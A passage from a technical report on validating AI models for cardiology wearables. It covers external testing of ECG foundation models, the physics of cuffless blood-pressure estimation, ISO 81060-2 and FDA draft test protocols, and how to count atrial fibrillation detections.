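The researchers also retrained the networks with extra weight on pressures that were common in each external dataset. This cut the error on Sensors from 35.7 to 23.0 mmHg, which is still worse than the guess. The method requires knowing the distribution of true pressures at the new site, so a maker who uses it has to test the retrained model again.

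### DeepECG in eleven outside cohorts

The DeepECG study is a much larger and more successful external validation. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* compares two models, both trained to detect 77 conditions using about a million labelled ECGs recorded at the Montreal Heart Institute. The self-supervised model was also pre-trained on 1.9 million unlabelled ECGs. The researchers tested both models on 881,403 ECGs from eleven other cohorts, seven from hospitals and four public. They set the cut-off for each condition on Montreal data and used the same cut-offs for every cohort.

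The supervised model's AUROC was 0.992 in Montreal, 0.980 in the public cohorts and 0.983 in the other hospitals. The self-supervised model's AUROCs were within 0.002 of these. This is strong evidence, with three qualifications, that a model can read 12-lead ECGs from other hospitals.

The AUROCs pool all 77 conditions into one ranking, so a model scores well partly by giving common conditions higher probabilities than rare ones, whatever the ECG shows. For heart attack and poor blood supply to the heart, the supervised model's AUROC fell from 0.984 in Montreal to 0.867 in the public cohorts. The pooled AUROC of 0.980 does not show this drop.

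About 242,000 of the 881,403 ECGs came from MIMIC-IV, a database from one US hospital. The researchers counted these ECGs as external, although the self-supervised model had been pre-trained on the other 70% of the database. The two parts shared no patients, so this is domain overlap at most, but the hospital wasn't new to that model.

The result also depends on how the researchers prepared the signals. They removed baseline drift and mains interference, then rescaled each signal to the voltage range of the Montreal recordings. These steps raised the AUROC from 0.813 to 0.988 on the UK Biobank cohort and from 0.828 to 0.995 on a Canadian cohort. Their rule for detecting interference compares each recording with a dataset average. If that average has to be calculated separately for each new hospital, the software needs a batch of local ECGs before it can process the first patient, and the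 maker must specify how to collect them.

Models that performed similarly in Montreal differed when tested on patients from another hospital. Researchers fine-tuned ECGFounder, ECG-FM and both versions of DeepECG to predict atrial fibrillation within five years. All four had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.74 in Montreal. On MIMIC-IV patients, the two DeepECG models scored 0.715 and 0.711, while the other two fell to 0.62 or lower. Prior training on MIMIC-IV probably doesn't explain the gap, because the supervised DeepECG model had never trained on that dataset.

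The choice between the two DeepECG models depends on how much labelled data a task has. With 10% or more of the training data they performed equally well, but with 1% the self-supervised model's AUROC was 0.09 higher. Its largest gain on a clinical task was in distinguishing two genetic types of long QT syndrome, an inherited rhythm disorder, where its AUROC was 0.931 compared with 0.850 for the supervised model. That test had only 127 ECGs, all from Montreal, so the gain needs confirming elsewhere. For routine ECG reading, the supervised model is the better choice because it is equally accurate and far smaller.

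### Other sensors and daily life

Changing the device often changes the signal more than changing the hospital does. ECG machines record at different sampling rates, and the DeepECG study found that ECGFounder and ECG-FM read ECGs better after the signals were converted to 500 samples per second. The shape of the PPG pulse also depends on whether the sensor is on a finger, wrist or ear.

*PulseLM* (Pham, Wu et al., 2026) combines sixteen public PPG datasets and lists the source of each. Ten are finger recordings from clinics and three come from daily life. All six that include blood pressure are finger recordings from clinics, so none of them can support a claim about blood pressure measured by a watch. Aurora-BP, which is not among the sixteen, has wrist PPG from more than 1,000 people, recorded in a laboratory and over 24 hours of daily life, but only from one family of devices.

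Pre-training on hospital signals may not prepare a model for wearables. Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Specialization Capability of PPG Foundation Models for Wearable Signals*, report that PPG foundation models did not consistently beat general time-series models, even after full fine-tuning. They then removed the parts of each network that contributed least to the task and fine-tuned the rest. By their count, this won 82.8% of comparisons on tasks that predict a number and 87.5% on classification tasks. The method is their own and requires labelled data from the new device, so a manufacturer that changes sensors should plan to collect new labels and test the model again.

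A developer can separate the effect of a device from the effect of its users by having the same people wear the old and new sensors at the same time. Any disagreement between the outputs then comes from the sensors or their positions. The test should run the software that will ship. *Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Estimation Using PPG From Methods to Clinical Translation* (2026), a review, warns that compressing a network to fit on a small device changes it, so results from the full-size version don't carry over. The developer should then test the device in daily life against a reference measurement that works while people move, and report how often the device gave no reading.

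### Subgroups that an average hides

A pooled score mostly reflects the largest group. Suppose 95% of the people with atrial fibrillation in a test have light or medium skin and 5% have dark skin. If the model detects the condition in 92% of the first group and 60% of the second, its pooled sensitivity is still 90.4%.

Results should be reported separately by age and sex, partly because a model can use either as a shortcut. A model that infers age from the pulse and outputs the typical blood pressure for that age has a fair average error, but it will misjudge a 30-year-old with hypertension. DeepECG's developers compared three age groups and the two sexes. Sensitivity differed by less than 10 percentage points and the false alarm rate by less than 2, which they described as minimal disparities. A sensitivity gap of nearly 10 points would mean almost ten more missed cases per 100 patients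 with the condition in one group, so a hospital should ask for the actual figures for each condition.

The best evidence on skin pigment still comes from pulse oximeters, which miss low blood oxygen more often in Black patients. An oximeter compares how much light of two colours the blood absorbs, so anything that shifts the balance between them biases the reading, even when the pulse signal is clean. A rhythm detector relies on the timing of beats and is more likely to fail because the signal is weak. The software may then reject more recordings from people with dark skin, while appearing equally accurate across skin tones on the recordings it keeps. Testers should therefore report the share of recordings rejected for each skin tone alongside the accuracy. Recorded race is a poor substitute for measured skin tone, which varies widely within each racial category.

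There is little direct evidence on PPG foundation models. The wrist study had six people in the darkest skin category. Even if a model were right about all six, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would extend down to 54%. FDA's skin-tone quotas for blood pressure studies are meant to prevent such gaps.

Data-quality filters can remove patients with arrhythmia or low perfusion before testing begins. The four-dataset blood pressure benchmark excludes segments with heart rates outside 35 to 140 beats per minute and segments whose peaks vary too much in height. Recordings of fast atrial fibrillation can fail both checks. PulseDB's correlation filter may likewise remove patients whose finger pulse is weak because their vessels have narrowed. Studies should therefore report how many people and recordings each filter removed, separately for people with and without arrhythmia or low perfusion.

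The number of people a study needs depends on the size of the gap it must detect between groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 90% sensitivity at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 200 people with the condition in each group. For 85% compared with 90%, it needs about 680. If one person in ten has the condition, that means testing 2,000 or 6,800 people per group, unless the developer recruits patients who already have a diagnosis. For blood pressure, if errors have a standard deviation of 10 mmHg between people, detecting a 3 mmHg difference in mean error takes about 175 people per group. Adding more recording windows from the same people does little to reduce these numbers.

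Testing many subgroups increases the risk of finding a difference that isn't real. With ten independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Developers should name the few subgroups with a physiological reason for concern before the study starts, and recruit enough people for each. If they cannot recruit enough people with dark skin or poor circulation, the labelling should state that accuracy in that group is unknown.

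## Validating a blood pressure reading

To measure blood pressure with a cuff, a trained observer inflates it around the upper arm until the artery closes, then slowly deflates it while listening with a stethoscope. The cuff pressure at which thumping sounds appear is the systolic pressure, and the pressure at which they disappear is the diastolic. A PPG sensor on a watch usually applies no known pressure, so the software has to infer blood pressure from the pulse. Because people may change a drug dose based on the result, the maker has to show that the estimates are accurate in new people and stay accurate when their blood pressure changes.

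### From pulse to pressure

*The use of photoplethysmography for assessing hypertension*, a 2019 review, separates methods that use the delay between pulse signals from methods that use the shape of a single PPG waveform. The delay methods have the clearer physics. Higher pressure stretches the artery wall, a stretched wall is stiffer, and a pulse travels faster along a stiffer tube. The standard model is

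c² = E × h / (ρ × d), with E = E₀ × exp(αP) and T = L / c

Here c is the speed of the pulse, E the stiffness of the wall, h its thickness, d the artery's diameter, ρ the density of blood, L the length of the path, T the transit time and P the pressure. E₀ is the stiffness at zero pressure, and α describes how quickly the wall stiffens as pressure rises. Solving for pressure gives

P = (1/α) × [ln(L²ρd / (hE₀)) − 2 ln T]

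The device measures only T, and everything in the first logarithm depends on the wearer's arteries. With a typical α of 0.017 per mmHg, a 10% shorter transit time means a pressure about 12 mmHg higher. But an artery with twice the E₀ produces the same transit time at a pressure 41 mmHg lower. The software therefore can't distinguish a stiff artery at normal pressure from a supple one at high pressure using transit time alone.

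Arterial stiffness also changes within one person. Arteries contain muscle that tightens in the cold, under stress and with some drugs. An increase in this tightness, called vascular tone, can change the pulse within minutes, even if blood pressure doesn't change by a matching amount.

Most wearables that use timing measure pulse arrival time, which includes the pre-ejection period. Suppose the arrival time is 250 milliseconds and the pre-ejection period shortens by 20 milliseconds because the wearer is excited. If the software treats the arrival time as transit time, the formula gives a rise of about 10 mmHg, even if the pressure hasn't changed.

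Waveform shape has a weaker physical basis for estimating blood pressure. Stiff arteries return reflected waves sooner, which alters the pulse, but so does the tone of the small vessels near the skin that the sensor records. The PPG pulse is largest when the sensor presses about as hard as the average pressure in the artery, so a tighter strap can change the waveform even when blood pressure is steady. Arm height also introduces error, because the weight of the blood raises pressure in the wrist by about 0.8 mmHg for each centimetre below the heart, or about 31 mmHg when the wrist hangs 40 centimetres below it.

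### The sceptics and the developers

In the roadmap by Charlton and colleagues, Ramakrishna Mukkamala writes that waveform analysis could help manage hypertension and catch low pressure after surgery, but that accurate results usually require cuff readings at intervals, for example monthly. If so, the pulse waveform can show at most the change in pressure since the last cuff reading, and the dispute is about how much of that change it captures.

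Mukkamala also co-wrote the American Heart Association's scientific statement on cuffless devices, published in December 2025 with Jordana Cohen as first author. The association's summary, *Top Things to Know*, calls the advantages of these devices theoretical and warns that their accuracy may vary with skin tone, age, body shape and health. An international panel reached a similar position in *JAMA Cardiology* earlier in 2025, according to UW Medicine's *Caution advised toward ‘cuffless devices’ BP readings* (2025).

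The physical reason for this caution is that several causes produce the same pulse, and a larger network can't recover information that the signal doesn't contain. Networks trained on PulseDB did only slightly better than guessing on new people. This does not rule out accurate estimates, since pulse shape may carry some information about stiffness that the delay lacks, and a long recording may show how a person's vessels respond. Measurements are needed to determine whether that information is enough.

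Developers point out that the cuff is poorly suited to tracking blood pressure between clinic visits. In ordinary use it inflates a few times a day at most, and a 24-hour cuff monitor can wake the wearer and so raise the pressure being measured, as *Evaluation of Alysis-001 cuffless blood pressure estimation algorithm* (2026) notes. *Validation of ring-type cuffless blood pressure (BP) monitoring device* (2026) cites a finding that only half of patients kept the same night-time pattern, a normal fall or a blunted one, when they repeated the 24-hour test. *Cuffless Blood Pressure Monitoring Devices* (Parati, Ochoa and colleagues, 2026), a statement for the European Society of Cardiology, calls cuffless devices a promising innovation.

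Averaging more readings reduces only the errors that vary from one reading to the next. Suppose a device's errors have a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, made up of random error and an offset that is constant for each person and has a standard deviation of 6 mmHg across people. Averaging 100 readings per person lowers the 8 to about 6, and averaging more cannot lower it below 6. If a patient's readings were 6 mmHg too low on average, a doctor could not discover this even from a thousand of them a month.

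Some cuffless devices don't infer blood pressure from correlations. The maker of the Biozen BP1000, which FDA has cleared for spot readings, attributes the device's accuracy to direct measurement principles, according to Medical Device Network. A device can measure pressure directly if the user presses a finger against a force sensor. The sensor measures the applied pressure, and the software finds the pressure at which the pulse is strongest, as an automatic cuff does. This method doesn't support blood pressure readings from a watch that reads the pulse passively.

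### The error limits

The usual limits come from ISO 81060-2, the international standard for testing automatic cuffs. A study needs at least 85 people, with three comparisons each against readings taken by trained observers with a stethoscope. The readings must include both high and low pressures. For instance, at least 20% of the systolic readings must be 140 mmHg or more, and at least 5% must be 100 mmHg or less.

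The standard applies two criteria to the errors. Across all 255 comparisons, the mean error must lie within 5 mmHg of zero and the standard deviation must not exceed 8 mmHg. Researchers often write this as 5 ± 8. For the other criterion, testers average each participant's three errors and compute the standard deviation of those 85 averages. Its limit shrinks as the mean error grows:

| Mean error (mmHg) | Largest permitted standard deviation (mmHg) |
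|---|---|
| 0 | 6.95 |
| 2 | 6.65 |
| 4 | 5.64 |
| 5 | 4.79 |

These figures follow from the requirement that an error have an 85% chance of being 10 mmHg or less. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, 85% of them fall within 1.44 standard deviations, so the standard deviation can be at most 10 / 1.44 = 6.95 mmHg. A device with a mean error of 5 mmHg is already halfway to the 10 mmHg limit on one side, so its errors must vary less. Studies that report only "5 ± 8" leave out the stricter part of the standard.

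*Advances in principles and technologies of non-mechanical blood pressure monitoring*, a 2026 review, found that some studies met the error limits without enrolling 85 people or enough people with abnormal pressures. Leaving out abnormal pressures makes the limits easier to meet, because a device whose estimates are biased towards 120 mmHg is nearly right for most healthy people.

### How initialisation can hide a device that does nothing

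In the formula above, an initial cuff reading sets the personal constant at the time of that reading. The device can then display the cuff reading plus any change the software infers from the pulse, and the cuff reading may account for nearly all of the accuracy.

A hypothetical device that ignores its sensor and always repeats the initial cuff reading could pass both accuracy criteria if participants are tested at rest shortly after initialisation. If their pressures then differ from the cuff readings by 0 ± 7 mmHg, the device meets the 5 ± 8 mmHg limits. It also meets the stricter criterion if a component of this error with a standard deviation of 6 mmHg persists across each person's three readings and the rest is random. The participants' average errors then have a standard deviation of 6.4 mmHg, below the limit of 6.95 mmHg.

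This device's readings would also correlate strongly with the reference on the usual scatter plot. If the standard deviation of pressure between people is 20 mmHg, the correlation is 0.94 (20 / √(20² + 7²)), but only because people with high pressure at initialisation still have high pressure a few minutes later.

Now suppose the testers change the participants' pressures, so that 30% of the readings are 15 mmHg above the initial value, 30% are 15 mmHg below it and the rest are unchanged. The changes alone give the errors a standard deviation of

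√(0.3 × 15² + 0.3 × 15²) ≈ 11.6 mmHg

Adding the resting scatter of 7 mmHg raises the spread of the errors to 13.6 mmHg. The errors on rises and falls cancel, so the mean error is still zero, but the device fails because the spread exceeds the 8 mmHg limit.

The same calculation shows how much of a change in blood pressure a real device must capture to pass. If its resting scatter is 7 mmHg and it captures a fraction k of every change, its error variance is 7² + (1 − k)² × 135, which is below 8² only when k exceeds two thirds. A device with a resting scatter of 5 mmHg needs to capture only about 46% of each change, so it could pass while showing a rise of 15 mmHg as a rise of 7.

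Developers should compare the device, on their own data, with a baseline that simply repeats the cuff reading. They should also plot the change in the device's reading against the change in the reference. A slope of 1 means that the device follows the pressure, and a slope of 0 means that it repeats the cuff reading. They should report mean errors separately for rises and falls, because a device that lags can have a mean error near zero overall while reading about 8 mmHg too low after rises and 8 mmHg too high after falls.

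A blood pressure model that receives an initial cuff reading as an input can learn to copy that reading instead of tracking changes in pressure. The risk is especially high with foundation models pre-trained by pairing segments from the same person. Their features may barely change when the person's pressure does, which would make copying the cuff reading the easiest solution for the final predictor.

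A bad initial reading also affects later ones. If someone takes it while anxious, when their pressure is 12 mmHg above usual, later readings may be 12 mmHg too high until the next initialisation. Because these readings will agree with one another, the wearer may think they are right.

### FDA's draft tests

FDA's *Cuffless Non-invasive Blood Pressure Measuring Devices* (2026), a draft guidance issued on 23 January, is designed to identify devices that only repeat the cuff reading used to calibrate them. FDA published it for comment only and marked it "Not for implementation", so a maker should check for a final version before fixing a study protocol. However, FDA says the recommendations reflect its current review practices, so they are a fair guide to what reviewers already ask for.

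| Test | Devices that need it | When testers take the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Static | All that display an absolute pressure | Shortly after set-up or initialisation |
| Stability | Those that rely on initialisation or on memory of an earlier state | At about the midpoint and at the end of the period for which the maker promises accuracy |
| Change | The same devices, and those that adjust their output using age, weight or other personal inputs | After systolic pressure has moved by at least 15 mmHg, or diastolic by at least 10, in each direction |

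If users must initialise a device every 28 days, as Samsung requires for its watch, FDA would expect a static test on day 1 and stability tests around day 14 and on day 28. It suggests varying the time of day, since blood pressure follows a daily rhythm. The stability tests would detect software that drifts, but they might not detect the repeating device, whose output never drifts, if participants' resting pressures are about the same four weeks later.

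The change test is therefore worth reading first. The FDA draft recommends that at least 30% of the test's readings be large increases and at least 30% large decreases, as in the invented example above. Only participants whose pressure moved far enough count, so a manufacturer can't improve a poor result by including people whose pressure stayed the same. But the draft sets no separate limits for rises and falls, so a reviewer has to ask for the results for each.

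The method testers use to change blood pressure also matters. Exercise raises blood pressure and pulse rate together, so a network can appear to track pressure when it is tracking pulse rate. Cold water on the hand tightens the small vessels, which alters the PPG directly. A drug that relaxes the arteries can lower pressure while the pulse speeds up, so it better separates pressure from pulse rate. The FDA says natural changes are often more representative of real use but harder to obtain on demand, and it invites manufacturers to discuss their plans for using them.

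Each test must meet the limits in both criteria of ISO 81060-2, and its results cannot be pooled with those of another test. Participants sit at rest unless the manufacturer claims that the device also works in other conditions. Claims that cover sleep, walking or other postures may need further testing, so a seated study alone does not validate a watch's overnight readings.

FDA recommends checking intermittent readings against those taken by a trained observer with a cuff and stethoscope, and continuous readings against a pressure line in an artery, as described in ISO 81060-3. The arterial line measures pressure at every beat, but it is invasive, and most people who have one are in surgery or intensive care. Good agreement in these patients is limited evidence of accuracy in a healthy person asleep at home.

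### How many people, and which

The FDA recommends at least 85 participants aged 21 to 50, at least 30% of them women and at least 30% men. It typically wants another 85 for each special population the claim covers, such as people over 50, children, pregnant women, people with arrhythmias or people taking drugs that act on the blood vessels. At least 20% of the over-50s should come from the oldest ten-year band. A maker who wants to cover adults of all ages, including those with atrial fibrillation, would therefore need about 255 people. Each would have to attend repeatedly if the device needs initialisation.

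At least a quarter of participants should fall into each of three bands of the Monk skin tone scale (1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10, from lightest to darkest), which means at least 22 people per band in a group of 85. This quota prevents the near-total absence of dark skin found in some PPG datasets, but 22 people are too few to establish that accuracy is equal across bands. If errors have a standard deviation of 8 mmHg, the mean error for a band of that size is uncertain by about 3.5 mmHg in either direction.

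Even a sample of 85 people leaves some doubt about whether a device meets the stricter ISO criterion. Suppose each person's average error is calculated, and these 85 averages have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6.5 mmHg. The device passes, because the limit on the standard deviation is 6.95 mmHg when the mean error is zero. But the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 5.6 to 7.7 mmHg, so the true value could be above the limit.

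In its draft, FDA says only that there "may be additional sample size considerations" for devices that use AI. A larger study makes sense because a network's errors may be concentrated in types of patients who were rare in its training data, and a sample of 85 people will include few of them. Having more weights is not in itself a reason to test a locked network on more people, since the test measures its output. A maker who screens dozens of candidate networks also needs a separate group of participants for choosing among them. FDA recommends early discussions with the agency for all new cuffless devices, and a maker with a foundation model should settle the sample size in those discussions, before recruiting anyone.

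### The other protocols

Several other protocols overlap with FDA's draft, and a maker can claim to follow one of them after a study that covers much less.

| Protocol | Devices it covers | Status and relation to FDA's draft |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 81060-2 | Automatic cuffs that give intermittent readings | Published in 2018 and amended in 2020 and 2024; source of the error limits |
| ISO 81060-3 | Continuous automatic monitors | Published; FDA recommends its arterial-line method |
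| ISO 81060-7 | Cuffless devices that give intermittent readings | In draft |
| IEEE 1708 | Wearable cuffless devices | Published in 2014; FDA recognises only parts of it |
| European Society of Hypertension, 2023 | Cuffless devices that give intermittent readings | Published; six tests, including sleep and arm position |

ISO 81060-2 was designed for cuffs, which take each reading independently of earlier ones, so it doesn't test how well a device tracks changes in blood pressure. *Advancements and challenges in blood pressure monitoring using pulse wave propagation*, a 2026 review that re-evaluated methods against this standard, concludes that meeting the 5 ± 8 mmHg criterion is not enough even for a resting test. It recommends also measuring the strength of agreement and performance across the population, and applying standards written for blood pressure changes to any device that claims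 to track them.

ISO 81060-7 should eventually fill the gap in validation standards for cuffless devices. The American Heart Association's *Letter to the Editor* (2026) cites a committee draft from 2025, and a second committee draft followed in August 2026. National standards bodies still comment on committee drafts, so the tests may change and no manufacturer can claim conformity yet.

IEEE 1708, a standard from an engineers' association, already required tests after a change in pressure and after time had passed since initialisation. FDA nevertheless rejects two of its clauses, one because it does not believe the measurement method gives valid readings, and the other because it sees no statistical justification for the acceptance criteria. Those criteria grade a device by its mean absolute error, with an A for 5 mmHg or less and a D for 7 mmHg or more. A device that is exactly right on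 90% of readings and wrong by 50 mmHg on the rest, half too high and half too low, has a mean absolute error of 5 mmHg and gets an A, even though its standard deviation is 15.8 mmHg, nearly twice the ISO limit.

The European Society of Hypertension's protocol comes closest to testing devices as people ordinarily use them. Its six tests cover accuracy at rest, arm position, response to blood pressure treatment, the difference between waking and sleep, exercise, and stability until the next initialisation. The treatment test matters most to doctors adjusting blood pressure drugs, because the drugs alter the arteries as well as the pressure. A wearable that measures only arterial tone could therefore show a pressure change in the right direction but of the wrong size.

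A device can do well on the test of waking and sleep without measuring blood pressure, and a reviewer should rule this out. Suppose systolic pressure falls at night by an average of 15 mmHg, with a standard deviation of 7 mmHg between people. A watch that detects sleep from lack of movement and subtracts 15 will estimate the fall with errors of 0 ± 7 mmHg, without using the pulse signal. It will also report a normal fall in people whose pressure stays high all night, the patients doctors most want to find. Studies should report the fixed subtraction as a baseline beside the device's own result.

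### Recent studies and cleared devices

Recent studies have begun to use the European tests, though usually only some of the six. *Assessment of photoplethysmography-based blood pressure determinations*, the RECAMO study (2025), evaluated a PPG wristband initialised with a cuff in patients at a Dutch teaching hospital between June and December 2023. One group wore it for longer than the other, which let the researchers run the tests for recalibration, arm position, and differences between waking and sleep. Participants were already undergoing 24-hour heart or blood pressure monitoring, so they resemble real patients more than healthy volunteers do. The researchers excluded anyone with diagnosed chronic atrial fibrillation, so the study provides no evidence for that group.

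The Alysis-001 study tested a cuffless algorithm on the waking and sleep test in people with hypertension, and the ring study compared night-time change with a 24-hour cuff monitor. A seated study can't show whether a device tracks changes in blood pressure during sleep. But many patients' night-time pattern differs from one cuff recording to the next, so a single night's comparison may make a device look better or worse than it is. Repeating the comparison on a second night would show how much of the disagreement comes from the cuff reference.

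FDA has cleared several devices. Its *Medical Devices that Incorporate Sensor-based Digital Health Technology* lists the G0 system from the Swiss company Aktiia, cleared on 2 July 2025. The system works with an optical wristband called Hilo, which HotHardware's *First Cuffless Blood Pressure Monitor Cleared By FDA* describes as the first cuffless monitor cleared for sale without a prescription in the United States.

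In October 2026, *FDA Clears First Continuous Cuffless Blood Pressure Ring* (Yesil, 2026) reported that a cleared ring from Happy Health measures blood pressure passively from the finger, without a cuff or initialisation, and that an 85-patient trial had compared it with arterial lines. *Happy Health Blood Pressure Monitor (K254000)* (Innolitics, 2026), a consultancy's copy of the FDA record, confirms the clearance and dates it to 3 September. The ring has the product code that FDA's draft covers. Neither source gives test results, so the size of the errors, the range of pressures and the participants' condition remain unclear.

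The draft requires at least 85 people for a single population, and would call for at least 170 if the ring is for adults of all ages. FDA received the application in 2025, before it issued the draft, so the company may have agreed a different plan with the agency. Because the ring uses no cuff reading, it cannot simply repeat one. It also faces less testing under the draft, which requires only the static test for a device that uses no initialisation, memory or personal inputs. A hospital that wants to use such a ring to spot falling pressure should ask how its readings changed when arterial pressure changed, since an arterial-line study records both.

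Clearance doesn't answer these questions by itself, and sources disagree about how much it shows. Cohen told Smith, in *Why your patients should think twice on cuffless BP devices*, that clearance "makes no representation of the accuracy of the device". Yesil writes that clearance confirms accurate measurement. Cohen's claim is too strong for devices reviewed under the practices the draft describes, because FDA asks for accuracy data in those reviews. But the decision FDA publishes is only a finding of substantial equivalence, and the buyer may never see the measurement errors. A hospital committee should ask the maker for the full results, including both ISO criteria for every test.

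Companies can make similar claims with much less evidence. *This smart ring makes a blood pressure promise* (Vargas, 2026) describes the $399 Signal Ring, which is advertised as measuring systolic and diastolic pressure without a cuff. As of July, it had neither FDA clearance nor published clinical results.

### Reading a benchmark error against these tests

Most papers on foundation models report only a mean absolute error (MAE) for blood pressure. It can't establish that a device would pass, but a high enough value establishes that it would fail on those recordings. For any set of errors,

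MAE ≤ √(mean error² + standard deviation²)

A device with a mean absolute error above 9.4 mmHg must break at least one of the ISO limits (a mean error within ±5 mmHg and a standard deviation of at most 8 mmHg), whatever the distribution of its errors. If the errors are normally distributed with no bias, a standard deviation of 8 mmHg corresponds to a mean absolute error of only 6.4 mmHg.

In the benchmarks by Kataria and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, the leading foundation models had systolic errors of 9.5 to 17.1 mmHg. All of these exceed 9.4 mmHg, so none of the models, as they stand, would pass the resting test on those recordings. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the models had no initial cuff reading and some of the reference values were noisy. Even so, the results rule out presenting such a model as a cuffless monitor that needs no initialisation.

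A low error is harder to interpret. The regression on age, height and weight had an error of 7.3 mmHg on the smartphone recordings without using any signal, and the hypothetical device that repeats its cuff reading would have an error of about 5.6 mmHg. A benchmark can also produce a similar error if most of its pressures are normal or if the same people appear in the training and test sets. A low error also does not show how accurate the readings are two weeks after initialisation.

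Before paying for a study in patients, a developer can use the same benchmark to compute the mean and standard deviation of the error for people whose pressure changed by at least 15 mmHg between recordings, separately for rises and falls. The developer should do the same for the baseline that repeats the cuff reading. If the model doesn't clearly beat that baseline in these people, a static test on 85 people would only show that their pressure stayed about the same while they sat still.

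## Validating the detection of atrial fibrillation

A readable ECG shows directly whether someone is in atrial fibrillation, whereas a cuff is an imperfect reference for blood pressure. The harder part of validating a rhythm detector is deciding what to count. For the same day of recording, sensitivity can be 25% if testers count episodes and 82% if they count minutes.

### What the pulse shows and what needs an ECG

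In atrial fibrillation the atria quiver, and impulses reach the ventricles at irregular times, so the intervals between pulses vary without a pattern. PPG shows this irregularity, but it cannot show whether P waves are absent, which would confirm the cause. Other conditions also make the pulse irregular.

One common measure of irregularity is the root mean square of successive differences between beat intervals:

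RMSSD = √(average of (next interval − this interval)²)

A perfectly regular resting pulse of 75 beats per minute has intervals of 800 milliseconds and an RMSSD of 0. If six premature beats in that minute each shorten one interval to 500 milliseconds and lengthen the next to 1,100, the RMSSD rises to 209 milliseconds. In atrial fibrillation with independent intervals and a standard deviation of 150 milliseconds, it is 212. A detector that relies on RMSSD alone can't tell the two apart. The order of the intervals helps, since a premature beat leaves a short interval followed by a long one, but premature beats too weak to produce a pulse obscure that pattern.

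Atrial flutter is even harder to detect. The atria beat very fast but regularly, and the ventricles often respond to every second or fourth beat, so the pulse can be regular. A detector that relies on irregular timing will miss these cases, although flutter also raises the risk of stroke. It will also miss atrial fibrillation when a pacemaker drives the ventricles.

Because PPG cannot settle such cases, the American College of Cardiology tells clinicians to follow up each patient's watch notification with a 12-lead or ambulatory ECG. A developer should also decide before the study whether flutter counts as a positive. Veeva's *Automated diagnostic performance of smartwatch ECG for arrhythmia detection*, a trial registration for an ECG algorithm, puts fibrillation and flutter in one category. Combining them is reasonable for an ECG, but in a PPG study it would lower the sensitivity, and excluding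 flutter would hide a real gap in detection.

### The reference ECG and its readers

The best reference is an ECG recorded at the same time as the PPG. Apple's irregular rhythm notification, which FDA authorised in 2018, was the first of its type. In the supporting study, participants wore the watch and an ECG patch together for up to a week. For each one-minute pulse reading that the software judged irregular, independent cardiologists labelled the matching stretch of ECG as normal (sinus) rhythm, atrial fibrillation, another irregular rhythm or unreadable, according to Innolitics' *Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature*, a copy of the FDA record. Reading only the flagged stretches gives the positive predictive value but not the sensitivity, because it leaves out any atrial fibrillation that the software missed.

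To measure sensitivity, someone has to read the whole reference recording, including the hours when the device reported nothing. *Accuracy of the Apple watch for detection of AF* (Wasserlauf, Vogel et al., 2023) compared the watch for six months with monitors already implanted in people with known atrial fibrillation. Implanted monitors catch rare episodes that a one-week patch would miss. But they detect episodes with their own software, so someone needs to check those episodes too.

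Readers also make mistakes, and these matter most when the condition is rare. Suppose 1% of ECG strips show atrial fibrillation, and a reader recognises all of those but also labels 1% of the others as atrial fibrillation. About half of the reader's atrial fibrillation labels are then wrong. A second, independent reader catches many of these errors but not all, because a strip that confuses one cardiologist tends to confuse another.

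In *Diagnostic performance of single-lead electrocardiograms from the Apple Watch and CART ring*, two cardiologists judged every ECG independently. A third reader can settle disagreements between two, or a panel of three can decide by majority. Either method works if the protocol specifies it in advance and the readers don't know the device's result. Dropping the strips on which readers disagree is a poor choice because it removes the hardest cases and makes the software look better. The study should report the number of strips on which readers disagreed.

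### Who belongs among the negatives

The CART ring study warns that most validation studies include only people in normal rhythm or atrial fibrillation, which probably overstates accuracy. For example, a hypothetical detector might have a specificity of 99% in people with a steady rhythm and 70% in people with frequent premature beats, who make up a tenth of its users. Its specificity across all users would then be 96.1%. If 1% of users have atrial fibrillation and the detector finds 95% of them, a study that excludes people with frequent premature beats would predict that 49% of positive results are correct, but only 20% would be correct in use.

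The people without atrial fibrillation in a validation study should include people with frequent premature beats, both atrial and ventricular, young people whose pulse rate varies with breathing, and enough people with other irregular rhythms to report their results separately. Apple's first submission tested deep breathing, vibration in a car, hand tremors and low perfusion, the last in 102 people. It also compared skin tones in 1,124 people and found no clinically relevant difference between the lightest and the darkest, but its summary does not give the accuracy for each skin tone.

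### Windows, episodes, minutes and people

Suppose someone has four episodes of atrial fibrillation in one day, lasting 6 hours, 30 minutes, 10 minutes and 4 minutes. The software marks 5.5 hours of the longest episode, misses the other three, and wrongly marks one 20-minute stretch as atrial fibrillation.

| Unit | Sensitivity | Other result | Use it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-second window | 660 of 808, or 82% | Specificity 98% | Comparing models during development |
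| Episode | 1 of 4, or 25% | Positive predictive value 1 of 2, or 50% | Linking symptoms to rhythm |
| Time in atrial fibrillation | 330 of 404 minutes, or 82% | Positive predictive value 94% | Following people already diagnosed |
| Person | Found | None | Notifying people without a diagnosis |

A study can report several correct results, so the clinical claim has to determine which is the main one. Scoring each window separately also makes a small study look large. *Accuracy and Usability of a Novel Algorithm for Detection of Irregular Pulse* reports a sensitivity of 98.2% for a smartwatch, or 54 of 55 thirty-second windows. The 40 older adults in the study wore the watch for about 42 minutes each, and only 314 of 2,538 windows were free of noise. The strength of the evidence depends on how many participants had atrial fibrillation, and the 55 windows could have come from very few people.

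For ECG software, two standards fix much of the counting. IEC 60601-2-47 covers portable ECG recorders, and ANSI/AAMI EC57 sets out how to test rhythm algorithms. Innolitics lists both among the standards for a program from the Polish company Medicalgorithmics, which FDA cleared in December 2025 and which uses a transformer. Testers first compare the software's beats with the reference beats. A detected beat counts as a match if it lies within 150 milliseconds of a reference beat, and the testers report results separately for premature beats from the ventricles and from above them. For atrial fibrillation they report both episodes and duration:

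Episode sensitivity = reference episodes that the software overlaps / all reference episodes

Duration sensitivity = overlapping time / total reference time

The episode-based positive predictive value divides by the number of episodes the software detected, and the duration-based value divides by the total time it labelled as atrial fibrillation. Any overlap counts as finding an episode, so software that labelled the whole hypothetical day as atrial fibrillation would have an episode sensitivity of 100% but a duration-based positive predictive value of only 28%. A reviewer therefore needs both measures.

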